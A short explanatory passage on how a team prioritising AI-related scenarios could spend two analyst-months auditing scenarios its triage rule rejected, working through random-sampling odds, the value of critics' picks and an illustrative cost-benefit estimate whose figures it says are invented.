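An AI team could reserve two of its 20 analyst-months for scenarios that its rule rejected. Suppose the register holds 500 such scenarios and the team has time for short checks on 20, chosen at random. If the rule was wrong about 5% of the 500, the team has about a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it finds none, it can be 95% confident that the rule was wrong about less than 14% of the scenarios, which still allows for about 70 mistakes in the register.

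If only one of the 500 scenarios matters, 20 random checks have only a 4% chance of including it. The team should therefore choose only some of the 20 at random, to measure how well the rule works, and let people who disagree with the rule choose the others. A biologist who thinks the team has misjudged a scenario is more likely than a random draw to find the important exception. But the team can't use the critics' choices to estimate how often the rule is wrong, because critics pick cases where they expect it to fail.

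If the team keeps two months in reserve, it gives up work that would have averted $0.02 billion of harm a year, at scenario E's rate of $0.01 billion per month. If the checks uncovered a scenario as valuable to analyse as C, the team could spend ten months on it and avert $0.5 billion a year, compared with $0.1 billion at E's rate. A 5% chance of finding such a scenario would therefore be enough to make up for the lost work. These figures are invented, and a real team couldn't know that chance in advance, but it could start to judge from the first year's checks whether two months was too much or too little.
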